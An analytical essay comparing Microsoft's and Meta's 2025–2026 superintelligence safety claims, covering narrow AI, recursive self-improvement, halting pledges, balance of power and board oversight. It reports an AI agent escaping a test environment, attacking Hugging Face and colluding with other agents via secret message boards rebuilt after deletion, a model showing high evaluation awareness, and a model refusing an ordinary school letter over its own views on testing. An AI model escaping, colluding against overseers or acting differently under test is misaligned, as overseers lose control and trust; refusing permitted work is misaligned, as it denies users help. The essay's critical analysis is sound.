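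Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, its medical diagnosis tool, in Science on 22 October 2026. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 journal cases. Generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On records from American emergency departments, the system got 80 percent right and the doctors 47 percent. These records came from the MIMIC-IV-ED dataset and represent more common complaints, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026).

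The system's advantage is therefore smaller when doctors can look things up, and smaller again on everyday cases, but it is still large. The comparison again included no specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that this was a simulation and did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Suleyman had already told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft's systems could diagnose "any rare condition found in the literature" better than people, a broader claim than either study tested.

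All this is good evidence that the system could be useful. Suleyman also uses MAI-DxO to support his claim that focused systems are easier to align and contain, but it is poor evidence for that. The researchers measured accuracy and cost, not whether somebody could turn the system to another purpose or how it would behave with more freedom.

MAI-DxO's design counts against the idea that a narrow domain limits capability. The panel runs on general-purpose models, and o3 scored almost 79 percent without it. 凤凰网 reports that much of the improvement in the later study came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Microsoft's example of a narrow superintelligence is a general model with medical instructions, and anyone with access to that model could give it different instructions.

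A better safety argument rests on the limits on MAI-DxO's actions. In the tests it could ask a question, order a test or name a disease, and people can supervise it fairly easily if a doctor reviews each of those steps before anything happens to a patient. But this is an argument for restricting a system's actions, and it would apply equally to a general model with the same limits and review. Microsoft may yet produce something closer to what the essay describes. Microsoft AI says in *Our values in operation* that it is creating a frontier model for healthcare with the Mayo Clinic. Whether that model is narrow will depend on how they train it.

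### Limited autonomy and self-improvement

According to the essay, people would have to contain a superintelligence forever because it would continuously improve itself. In an interview that Axios reported alongside the essay, Suleyman discussed the cost of safeguards and when to let AI systems learn by themselves. He said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI). "We are also pursuing RSI, and we should," he said.

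A month later he told Bloomberg that he saw no sign yet of AI systems improving themselves. He said the risk would rise if systems could set their own goals, improve their own code or act autonomously. He expected these capabilities, at least one of which Microsoft is pursuing, to start emerging within five years, or perhaps ten.

Suleyman can be consistent if the work stays under close supervision. An engineer might ask a model for a faster way to train its successor, test the suggestion and decide whether to use it. This is a mild form of self-improvement with a person still in charge. At the other extreme, a model would design, train and test its successor while people read occasional reports. Each human decision takes time, so a company that wants faster progress has a reason to remove those decisions one by one. Suleyman doesn't say at what point Microsoft would stop removing them.

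Restricting AI to particular domains would not prevent the process he fears, because AI research is a domain too. A system that could only build better AI would literally be "domain specific" and would still start that process. Restricting the finished product is not enough either. A diagnostic assistant could wait for a doctor's approval at every step even if the model inside it came from a laboratory where almost nobody was checking the work.

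### The promise to halt

Suleyman made his firmest promise in the Bloomberg interview, where he said that Microsoft would stop developing "a system that has the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Bloomberg Law's news item on the interview, left out the condition about proof.

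The condition matters because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under its frontier framework, Microsoft pauses only after it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, whereas under Suleyman's promise the work stops unless Microsoft can show that it is safe. Suleyman says nobody knows how to show this, so his promise, taken literally, would already rule out any self-improvement that might escape human control.

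But he softened it almost at once. The interviewer asked whether he meant that he would not release a superintelligence until he was confident people could control it, and he replied, "Yeah, I think that's right." This is a weaker position, because a developer can be confident without proof and can keep developing a system it has decided not to release. He then described containment and alignment as "red lines" that everyone in the industry should accept.

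The promise also covers only systems that Microsoft develops. If OpenAI built the kind of system Suleyman fears, nothing he said would prevent Microsoft from selling access to it.

| Question | The essay: build narrow, limited and subordinate AI | December 2025: halt a system that might run away |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Microsoft's Superintelligence Team, led by Suleyman | "We", with no named officer |
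| What do they do? | Put "real restrictions on autonomy", of no stated kind | Stop developing the system |
| What triggers it? | Nothing has to: the limits apply from the start | The system's "potential to run away" |
| How do they measure the trigger? | No measure of a domain or of autonomy | No test of that potential and no standard of proof |
| Who checks? | Nobody named, though he says oversight is welcome | Nobody named |
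| What follows if they do not do it? | Nothing | Nothing |

The halting promise is clearly better than anything in Zuckerberg's letter because it names an action that would cost the company money. Suleyman also told Bloomberg that developers should accept more audits and announce how close they are to the three risky capabilities, but he did not say who would carry out the audits or when the first announcement would come. If Microsoft published such an announcement every six months, outsiders could compare it with the company's products and research papers.

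In the essay, Suleyman promised to publish more about Microsoft's approach over the following months and years. He has done so, most fully in the draft code of conduct of September 2026.

### What remains open

Suleyman never defines "domain." Microsoft could make a system narrow by training it only on medical material, by connecting it only to medical tools, or by telling customers to use it only for medicine. The last is by far the weakest restriction, because the system keeps its general abilities. MAI-DxO had a narrow set of actions, but it ran on models with general training.

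How much autonomy Microsoft would permit is equally unclear. In December 2025 Suleyman described a feature of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, that could open browser tabs, click buttons and buy things. He thought it "quite safe" because it always asked permission before its next action. When the interviewer asked whether she could use an autonomous agent to buy her Christmas presents a year later, he said he was pretty certain she could. Buying presents is not very dangerous, but the example shows market pressure toward more autonomy. Microsoft could have limited how much money an agent may spend, or how long it may work, before a person has to approve.

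Suleyman asks who will assess whether people are about to lose control, and who "gets to judge" whether developers are serving humanity, but he answers neither question. He leads the team that would build the system, so he would be a poor choice as sole judge of whether to halt it.

The Bloomberg interviewer pressed Suleyman on this with an example from another part of Microsoft's business. The Guardian had reported that Israel's military might be using Microsoft's services for mass surveillance. Microsoft at first said it had no evidence of harm or of a breach of its terms, but it later disabled some of the services. Suleyman praised the Guardian's reporting and said the most a company can do is audit its systems and quickly remove customers who break the rules. Journalists raised the alarm in this case, but they would find it much harder to notice a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory.

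### Branding or candour

Goldman and Kahn call superintelligence "better marketing than science" for now, and regard it as a label that companies were putting on their existing AI work. They also think Microsoft chose the word "humanist" to set itself apart from the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta. Suleyman came close to agreeing when Bloomberg asked whether he was trying to distinguish Microsoft in this way. He said that was the company's position and cited its reputation for being careful, which he thought had won it 90 percent of America's largest listed companies as customers.

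Some readers on interest.co.nz dismissed Suleyman's article as "feel good PR fluff", arguing that financial pressure would shape Microsoft's decisions. Open's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* reports his estimate that competing at the frontier will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade. Sceptics doubt that Microsoft will keep its safety promises when it has to justify such sums to shareholders and its rivals promise less.

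Albergotti gives some support to the charge of safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary business as safety work, although he thinks Suleyman's concern is genuine. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, which he argues aren't asking for superintelligence and would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". Microsoft would therefore want controllable AI even if nobody feared a catastrophe. This makes it more likely to keep its promises where control helps sales, but is no guide to whether it would follow a rival that gained ground by letting its models improve themselves, or accept falling behind.

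Michael Davis, a research fellow at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that people who promote AI benefit from leaving "intelligence" and "autonomy" vague. Writing for UTS (2026), he notes that Suleyman predicted in February 2026 that AI would perform at a human level on "most, if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months. Davis found that the tasks Suleyman had in mind were mostly routine computer work, such as filling in spreadsheets, and he asks what makes this superintelligence rather than doing some things very fast. He may underrate the technology, given MAI-DxO's results, but he is right about the vagueness. It weakens Suleyman's safety case as well as his forecasts, because nobody can enforce a limit on autonomy without defining autonomy.

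Another group of critics distrusts the slogan "Humans matter more than AI". They think advanced AI systems might one day have experiences and interests of their own, and they find it disturbing that Microsoft wants cheap companions that are much cleverer than their users and permanently subordinate. Microsoft would also own these systems and sell their work, which would be much harder if the law recognized, or customers came to believe, that the systems deserved better treatment. This is a reason to be careful about taking Microsoft's word on the moral status of AI. These objections do not refute the case for control, because a system with interests of its own could still be dangerous, perhaps more so.

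Suleyman also faces objections from people who want to go faster. Albergotti cites a manifesto in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. If MAI-DxO works as well in hospitals as in simulations, the firm is right about this. But Suleyman calls himself an accelerationist, and told Goldman and Kahn that developers should go as fast as possible under the constraint that AI "doesn't harm us". He disagrees with the manifesto about that constraint, which he has yet to specify.

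Those who find Suleyman candid mostly point out that he is willing to say unwelcome things. Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Chief Succeeds Where Copilot Does Not* praises him for being open about what works and what doesn't, and for criticising Microsoft as readily as its competitors. Some readers in the AI safety community expected others to accuse him of safetywashing, but found the essay an honest attempt to face the problem and were surprised that it came from Microsoft. Albergotti adds that Suleyman was talking about these dangers long before ChatGPT made them a popular subject.

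The essay is the best evidence for this view. An executive who wanted only to reassure customers would probably not announce a superintelligence team and admit in the same text that nobody knows how to guarantee such a system is safe. The admission is more useful to outsiders than most of his promises, because if Microsoft ever says it is ready to build a general, self-improving system, they can ask what it has learned since November 2025 about keeping one under control.

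## Meta's 2026 argument that spreading superintelligence makes it safe

Zuckerberg devoted 26 words to safety in his 2025 letter. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words dated 10 August 2026, he argues that superintelligence becomes safe when everybody has it. He had previewed this argument two weeks earlier in the Wall Street Journal, calling for "balance of power as the foundation of safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

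Suleyman feared that nobody could control a superintelligence, and concluded that Microsoft should build something more limited. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people discuss. He thinks the worst outcome is for a single company, government or machine to have power that nobody else can match.

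He uses "superintelligence" loosely, defining it only as AI that exceeds human capacity. He writes of a superintelligent lawyer and a "cybersecurity superintelligence", which could both be narrow systems. But he also discusses whether humanity will keep control of AI at all, a question that makes sense only for general systems.

### The argument step by step

Zuckerberg's reasoning can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

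1. People hold conflicting values, and no technology can satisfy all of them at once.
2. Any single superintelligence would have to favour some values over others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, and this tends to produce good outcomes.
4. Therefore the foundation of safety is to distribute superintelligence widely, so that no person, company, government or AI system can dominate the rest.

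People's values do conflict. If one machine runs the schools, it cannot satisfy both a parent who wants strict exams and a parent who wants none. But nearly everyone wants to avoid a plague, keep the electricity on and be able to switch off a machine that misbehaves. A system could respect those limits without taking a side on exams.

The second premise is therefore strongest as an objection to a developer that wants one machine to decide what is good for humanity, an idea close to Altman's 2025 definition of alignment. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower aim of making systems follow human intent. Zuckerberg's argument also depends on that aim, because people can't use their agents to keep anyone in check if the agents ignore their instructions.

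Zuckerberg supports the third premise by pointing to democratic government, where rival institutions restrain each other. Extending this idea to AI has some theoretical support. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay inspired by evolutionary biology and game theory, argues that systems of mutually powerful agents tend to settle into an equilibrium. It also argues that even a misaligned AGI would be quite unlikely to subjugate people, and more likely to cooperate with them or avoid them.

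That argument depends on the agents being similarly powerful. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for AI, argues that a large enough strategic edge can make formal checks and balances irrelevant in practice. A parliament that controls a king's taxes can restrain him only while he needs the money. Rivals must also be able to see what the others are doing and respond before the damage becomes permanent.

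Even if rivals check one another, it doesn't follow that spreading superintelligence makes it safe. Spreading a dangerous ability makes tyranny harder, but it also increases the number of people who could do terrible harm on their own. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, objects that everyone, "good, evil, or ambivalent", would carry something like a machine god. Zuckerberg has to show that the protection against tyranny outweighs the extra danger, which could depend on whether the technology is used in, for example, a courtroom or a virus laboratory.

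### A lawyer and a hacker for everyone

Zuckerberg says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he expects justice would be fairer and quicker than it is today, when one side often has far more skill and money than the other.

This is his best example, because courts already do much to balance attack and defence. The claimant has to prove the case, the defendant gets time to answer, and a neutral judge can throw out a bad argument. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer today would gain from a brilliant free one.

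Some inequality would remain, because Meta plans to offer free versions and auction additional computing power. A landlord with two thousand flats could buy far more computing power for legal work than the tenant could. Suing would also become almost free, so the example works only if the court can handle the extra claims. If claims multiplied a hundredfold while the number of judges stayed the same, a person with a good defence might wait years to present it, and many would settle.

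Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, these AIs would "harden and update every system", leaving all systems more secure than they are today. He adds that widely used open-source software has proved safer because more people look for its flaws.

In cybersecurity, no judge makes the attacker wait. An attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find it, write a repair, test it and get it installed on every affected machine. AI speeds up the search for both, so whether the defender wins depends on how much it also speeds up writing, testing and installing repairs.

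Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides some evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of the flaws as serious and developers had patched 97.

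A backlog was to be expected because the project was only a month old. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found the data odd and complained that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it without the details. But if the figures are roughly right, about a thousand confirmed, serious flaws were still open. Defenders needed a head start, because criminals could have found many of those flaws too if everyone had received the same model on the same day.

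Zuckerberg largely accepts this for the near term. He proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before release. As in his 2024 essay on open source, he relies on the authorities having more computing power than criminals, and he now adds that the authorities will sometimes have better models. The balance he considers safe therefore favours defenders, and the biggest defender is the state, whose power he also wants to limit. In the long term he expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code provably secure. That would counter most hacking, but he gives no date, and someone would still have to install the new code on old machines in hospitals and factories.

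A recent incident better supports his argument. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this meant submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it instead used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, concluded that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

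Zuckerberg says the case involved patching vulnerabilities, while Hugging Face described a forensic analysis, but the difference hardly affects his point. Restrictions meant for attackers blocked a victim, and an open model was available to help. Providers could also have solved this problem by verifying customers' identities and lifting the restrictions for known defenders. But that takes time to arrange, and a small company in the middle of an attack may not yet have any provider's approval.

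### Waiting for harmful examples

Zuckerberg's approach to biological and chemical weapons changed a little between his July newspaper article and his August essay. In the article, he said governments and other institutions should coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly. In the essay, he put more weight on governments restricting the production and distribution of dangerous materials and approving new treatments faster. He still wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models.

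He asks for humility because there are few precedents. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than hacking. If harmful examples begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy".

The historical record suggests that few people want to do this, which is some comfort. But in the period it covers, an attacker needed years of training or expert accomplices, and a superintelligent tutor would remove those obstacles. The lack of profit also won't discourage someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Michael Nielsen (2024) describes the wider problem as science giving people ever more power to improve the world and to damage it.

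If one person in a million would release a dangerous virus if it were easy, a billion users would include a thousand such people. If safeguards and police stopped 99 percent of them, ten would succeed. These numbers are invented, but they show how a threat that is negligible while it requires rare expertise can become intolerable once it doesn't. Distributing AI widely doesn't supply the missing check here either, because a person with an excellent agent can still catch the disease, and a vaccine must still be tested and manufactured however quickly an AI designs it.

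Adjusting after the first bad cases works well when each case does limited harm. A bank that loses money to a new kind of fraud can study it and block the next attempt. But the first engineered pandemic might be a catastrophe. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, Meta could adjust its strategy afterwards but could not recall the model. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that if AI greatly speeds up technological change, there will be no time for slow trial and error.

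Read charitably, "harmful examples" might include failed plots, or a test in which novices using a model got alarmingly far. It would be sensible to act on either, but Zuckerberg doesn't say that he means them. Meta's own practice is stricter than his essay, and he could have centred his answer on it: the company added safeguards to Muse Spark 1.1 without waiting for anyone to misuse it.

His point about materials is good and doesn't depend on the rest of the theory. Governments can inspect laboratories and suppliers more easily than they can control knowledge, and those inspections would be worthwhile whoever holds superintelligence.

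### Alignment as loyalty to the user

Alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals of its makers or users. Zuckerberg leaves out the makers, defining alignment as ensuring that agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". He accuses most laboratories of using alignment to enforce a centralised set of values, and gives the example of a leading model that refused to help write to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

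If that happened as he describes, the model was a nuisance, and many users would share his irritation. People disagree about exams, and a company that trains one opinion into an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people has influence that nobody voted for. Loyalty to the user is a reasonable default for most requests.

Loyalty to the user can't be the whole of alignment, because some users want to hurt others. Zuckerberg allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", but he doesn't say where they lie. Somebody at Meta has to decide, and a model that refuses to help a poisoner is enforcing a value its user doesn't share. Milder conflicts are harder to settle. An agent selling a man's car, for example, might serve him best by hiding a fault from the buyer's agent. If billions of agents were this loyal to their users, everyone could find it harder to trust others.

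Zuckerberg's boldest claim is that widespread adoption would show that alignment has worked. He reasons that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, and won't trust agents that act against their interests. So if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Later in the essay he writes that this is true "by definition".

Users' trust in a system and its usefulness to them do not establish that it will behave well in conditions nobody has tested. That behaviour matters most when the system is far more capable than its user. People can trust a system that does not deserve it, and usefulness shows only that the system has done past tasks well.

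Suppose a woman's agent has handled her taxes, travel and medical appointments for three years. It has been very useful, and she has good reason to trust it. But she has only seen how it behaves on errands, when she can read its messages and switch it off. She has no evidence about how it would act if it controlled a bank's payment system, or if it had worked out that nobody could stop it.

A billion users would help somewhat by running into failures too rare for any test team to find, which the company could then correct. But they would all be using the agent while people remained in charge, so their experience would not show how it would behave if people lost control, which is the case that worries safety researchers. Meta's own framework allows for the possibility that a model behaves well only in some conditions.

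The privacy that Zuckerberg promises makes scrutiny even harder. In the fully private mode, not even Meta could see what an agent does. This protection is valuable, but each user would see only her own agent. If agents gave millions of people slightly bad financial advice that benefited someone else, no single user would be likely to notice, and nobody could examine all the conversations together.

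Popularity can be misleading evidence of safety. Billions of people use social media feeds, which Altman cites as an example of misaligned AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the related point that companies may find it attractive to deploy AI agents they control imperfectly, partly because of competition. Adoption also comes too late to serve as a safety test, since billions of people would already depend on the agents when the result became known.

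### What a hundredfold gain does to the balance

The essay contains a figure that can be used to test its theory. Zuckerberg writes that any laboratory that doesn't give its AI substantial computing power for recursive self-improvement will fall behind. If a self-improving system found ways to get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt, he warns, it could outweigh everyone else combined with only a fraction of the world's computing power and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

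A self-improving system would need only about 1 percent of the world's computing power for a hundredfold gain to put it ahead of all the others combined. If its share is s, its effective capacity after the gain is 100s, while everyone else still has 1 − s. It is ahead when 100s > 1 − s, or s > 1/101. According to Yank-Jacobs, five companies, including Meta, own two-thirds of the world's computing power, an average of about 13 percent each. A company of that average size could pass the threshold with less than 8 percent of its own chips.

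Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still committing "the significant majority" to people's own goals. Suppose that majority is 80 percent, a figure he doesn't give. If only the self-improving systems get the hundredfold gain, their 20 percent counts as 20 units and the people's 80 percent as 0.8, so the systems have about 96 percent of effective capacity.

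This difficulty arises because he switches units. He says that people must direct the significant majority of *intelligence*, but proposes to ensure this by reserving the majority of *computing power*, just after explaining how the two could differ by a factor of 100. At that ratio, the self-improving systems could have only about a quarter of 1 percent of the chips if people were to keep 80 percent of effective capacity.

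A smaller gain would also upset the balance, as the table shows for self-improving systems with 20 percent of the computing power.

| Advantage over everyone else's systems | Share of effective capacity |
|---|---|
| None: the gain is fully shared | 20% |
| 4 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 71% |
| 100 times | 96% |

Effective capacity isn't the same as power. People might still control the buildings and the electricity supply, and a hundred times more thinking may not produce a hundred times more influence. But Zuckerberg himself measures the balance by effective capacity, and the danger he describes depends on that measure.

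He could reply with his claim elsewhere in the essay that innovations in AI are "quickly copied and absorbed within months". If everyone soon gets the hundredfold gain, the effective share returns to 20 percent. How well this reply works depends on how fast AI improves as well as how fast innovations are copied.

Past progress was slow enough that a system with a six-month lead would not dominate. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 435* that researchers at Stanford and Together AI measured how accurately models that people can run on their own computers answer ordinary questions per watt of power, and found a 5.3-fold improvement in two years. This measure differs from Zuckerberg's, but it gives a sense of scale. At that rate, a system six months ahead has an advantage of about 1.5 times, so with 20 percent of computing power it would have about 27 percent of effective capacity.

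If a self-improving system achieved the hundredfold gain in one year, at a steady pace, a six-month lead would make the leader's computing power ten times as effective as everyone else's. The same 20 percent of computing power would then provide 71 percent of effective capacity. To keep that share below half, everyone else would have to copy each improvement within about three and a half months, or sooner if progress sped up.

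Rivals also need some way to copy it. Ideas now spread through published research, through staff who change employers, as Meta's 2025 recruits did, and through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. A self-improving system's advances might not spread in any of these ways. Its owner decides what to publish, and its work involves no researchers who can leave. Its answers may reveal little about how it runs on so little power, and rivals will never see them if the owner keeps the system inside the laboratory.

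Meta could shorten the delay on its own chips by applying every gain to its customers' agents, and it would have a commercial reason to do so, since cheaper computing makes the service cheaper. The theory would be close to a commitment if it included a rule that the self-improving system may not get more than, say, three months ahead of the agents people use, but Zuckerberg doesn't propose one.

That omission matters because he relies on the balance to make self-improving AI acceptable. He writes that an AI improving itself is by definition pursuing its own goals, and that this isn't inherently harmful, even if many people don't share those goals, as long as the balance favours people. He says laboratories should watch such a system carefully and coordinate if it shows signs of harmful behaviour. But he doesn't have to concede that the system will pursue its own goals, since engineers could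 choose the goals of a system that does AI research and approve each change it makes. Without that control, safety depends entirely on the balance, which by his own figure fails unless copying is very fast.

### Objections about control and ownership

Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg has turned safety into a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. He compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television series, where one family uses them to enforce a brutal peace. When the family splits and both sides have dragons, they fight a ruinous civil war, and nobody suggests giving everyone a dragon to make people safer.

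The Hugging Face incident is better evidence for Newton's argument than the dragon story, which proves nothing about software. The OpenAI agents involved used secret message boards to coordinate their escape, and set the boards up again after the company found and deleted them. Zuckerberg expects many agents to check one another, but these agents cooperated against the people supervising them. Agents built on the same model are likely to share its faults, so a billion copies of one company's agent may provide much less of a check than a billion independent agents would. Zuckerberg partly recognizes this problem, since he would like several laboratories to build models with different values.

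Newton also complains that the essay has no answer to harms "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The complaint is fair, given what Zuckerberg writes about waiting for examples. The month before, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government for a framework for slowing development. One of them was Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research.

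Anthony Aguirre doubts that there would be any power to distribute. He runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to pause advanced AI. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote him asking why Meta thinks it "or anyone" could control something exponentially smarter and faster than people. He pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times.

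Aguirre had set out the reasoning in a 2025 paper, *Control Inversion*, which Clark, who works at Anthropic, found quite persuasive. Aguirre argues that a system which is intelligent, general and autonomous enough increasingly absorbs power rather than granting it to the user the way an ordinary tool does. He imagines a chief executive who runs at a fiftieth of the company's speed, so that whole working weeks pass while the executive sleeps. The staff mean well, but they can't wait for every signature, so they work around the executive until the company in effect runs itself.

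In Meta's plan, the user is in the boss's position. A user whose agent negotiates with thousands of other agents overnight can't follow what it agreed to. If he insisted on approving everything, he would lose out to people who didn't. Even if everyone had a loyal agent and the agents checked each other perfectly, people might still end up deciding very little. Zuckerberg's theory is about balance among those who hold superintelligence, and he assumes they are people. Aguirre's objection is weaker for agents that do limited tasks at their user's request, like those in most of Zuckerberg's family examples, and much stronger for the self-improving systems Zuckerberg describes in his last pages.

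Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has argued for decades that AI should be widely distributed, so he agrees with Zuckerberg's goal. In a reply quoted in Jim Shimabukuro's roundup of the day's responses, he distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from power over the system itself. If every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's machines under Meta's licence, Meta has distributed only access. Goertzel calls this "home ownership in a company town". He adds that Zuckerberg says almost nothing about how engineers would build a superintelligence's values.

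Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* supports the aim of wider access and makes the same distinction. A company that can change everyone's agent overnight has power over its users even if it never exercises it. Open weights would weaken this objection considerably, because users could run the model elsewhere and Meta couldn't take it back. However, Meta also couldn't withdraw the model from a terrorist. Zuckerberg therefore faces a tradeoff between giving power away and being able to act against misuse.

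### The case for spreading power

Zuckerberg has good reason to say that concentrated control would be dangerous even if alignment worked. A single ruler with a perfectly obedient superintelligence could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation every government has needed until now, and whose refusal has sometimes stopped governments from acting. Newton, despite his scorn, calls concentrated AI power "terrifying". Zvi writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that even if you don't think superintelligence could wipe out humanity, it threatens the power of everyone who isn't developing it. Developers who ask to be trusted with superintelligence because they are careful have given no good answer to what happens when someone less careful, or the government, takes over the company.

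Zuckerberg is also right about secrecy. He thinks it is most dangerous for a laboratory to train powerful models and keep them to itself, however responsibly it explains the decision. If a laboratory with little more than 1 percent of the world's computing power secretly made that power a hundred times more effective, it would outweigh everyone else combined, and outsiders might not know. Unreleased models can also do harm, as the internal agent that attacked Hugging Face did. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that dislikes Zuckerberg, agrees with him that shared access to open-source AI matters for defence against hacking.

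However, the case against secret models doesn't require giving them to everyone. Inspectors could work inside the laboratories, and companies could publish what their unreleased systems can do. Zuckerberg's own proposal to share unfinished models with the government would also let outsiders examine them. It would give a single government early access to the world's most powerful AI as well, and he suggests that the government might keep "some period of advantage" in using it.

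## What Meta's 2026 essay promised and what followed

The August essay contains six statements about safety that an outsider can try to follow up. Zuckerberg writes that Meta is already giving its board of directors a say over releases. He promises that Meta will build a private mode, release some open models and, together with other companies, keep most computing power working on people's own goals. The other two statements are proposals for every leading developer, and one of them is to share unfinished models. He doesn't say that Meta will start on either proposal before the other developers agree.

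| Statement | Who acts? | What do they do? | What triggers it? | How do they measure it? | Who checks? | What follows if they do not do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doing:** board oversight | Meta's independent board | Approve release criteria and review each release | Each release | By criteria the essay doesn't give | The board itself | Nothing |
| **Will do:** private mode | Meta | Build a mode that it cannot read | No date | By whether Meta can see or hand over the data | Nobody named | Nothing |
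| **Will do:** open models | Meta | Release "some" | "Soon" | Any release would count | Anyone can look | Nothing |
| **Will do:** computing power | Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies together | Commit the "significant majority" to people's goals | Self-improving AI | No figure or method of counting | Nobody | Nothing |
| **Asks:** unfinished models | Leading laboratories | Share them with the government, along with engineers | Training of a new model | No stage of training given | The government would know what it received | Nothing |
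| **Asks:** critical systems | Leading laboratories | Help the government to secure them | Nothing has to | "Significant" resources, with no amount | Nobody | Nothing |

PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, also considered which of the essay's closing commitments anyone could check. It counted the board, the open models and, in principle, the private mode as checkable, but not the promise to "focus heavily on alignment", because Zuckerberg gives no measure for it.

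### The board of directors

Zuckerberg writes that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He says Meta is therefore "implementing" a structure in which its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He wants other companies to do the same. SiliconANGLE reported on the day the essay appeared that the board "is adopting" the structure. The work was still under way in August, and Zuckerberg gave no date for finishing it.

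It is unclear whether the directors could block a release. Suppose they approve a rule that a model must refuse 95 percent of dangerous biology requests, and a new model refuses only 90 percent. They would find that it falls short, but Zuckerberg doesn't say that this would stop the launch, or even that the review would come first. Under Meta's April framework, either of two executives can approve a release, and he doesn't explain what would happen if the directors disagreed with them.

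A company's board can legally overrule its chief executive on almost anything, including a launch, so Meta's directors could already have blocked a model. The new structure could still usefully add a duty to review every release. Directors who have approved a model can't easily claim afterwards that they knew nothing about it.

The bigger difficulty is that Zuckerberg can replace the independent directors. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, cites the company's annual report, which states that Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. He therefore controls who sits on the board. An "independent" director normally has no job at the company and no close business ties to it, but still needs Zuckerberg's support to stay on the board.

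A director who opposed a release would still have some influence, because listed companies have to disclose a director's departure and a resignation over an unsafe model would be front-page news. Zuckerberg could probably release the model anyway, but not without publicity. OpenAI's nonprofit is in a stronger position, because two attorneys general negotiated the terms of its control and can insist on them. No outsider has similar power over Meta's arrangement.

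Much also depends on who the directors are. In 2025 they included Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm published the manifesto against slowing AI down, and Dana White, who runs the fighting league UFC. Zuckerberg doesn't say in the essay that any director should know about AI safety or that the board may hire its own experts.

Without such experts, the directors would depend on test results from Meta's staff, which can be hard to interpret. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the outside tester Apollo Research found that the first Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising a test as a test) that Apollo had observed. A director who saw only a good score might not realise that it was weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

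Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews disputed posts, is a separate body. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss what AI companies could learn from it. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the Oversight Board, and a fellow member had recently argued that AI oversight needs independent and representative overseers and external standards. As a member, he naturally thinks well of the board's model, but the test is reasonable. Meta's directors don't do well on it, because their seats depend on one man's votes and they apply criteria that the company sets for itself.

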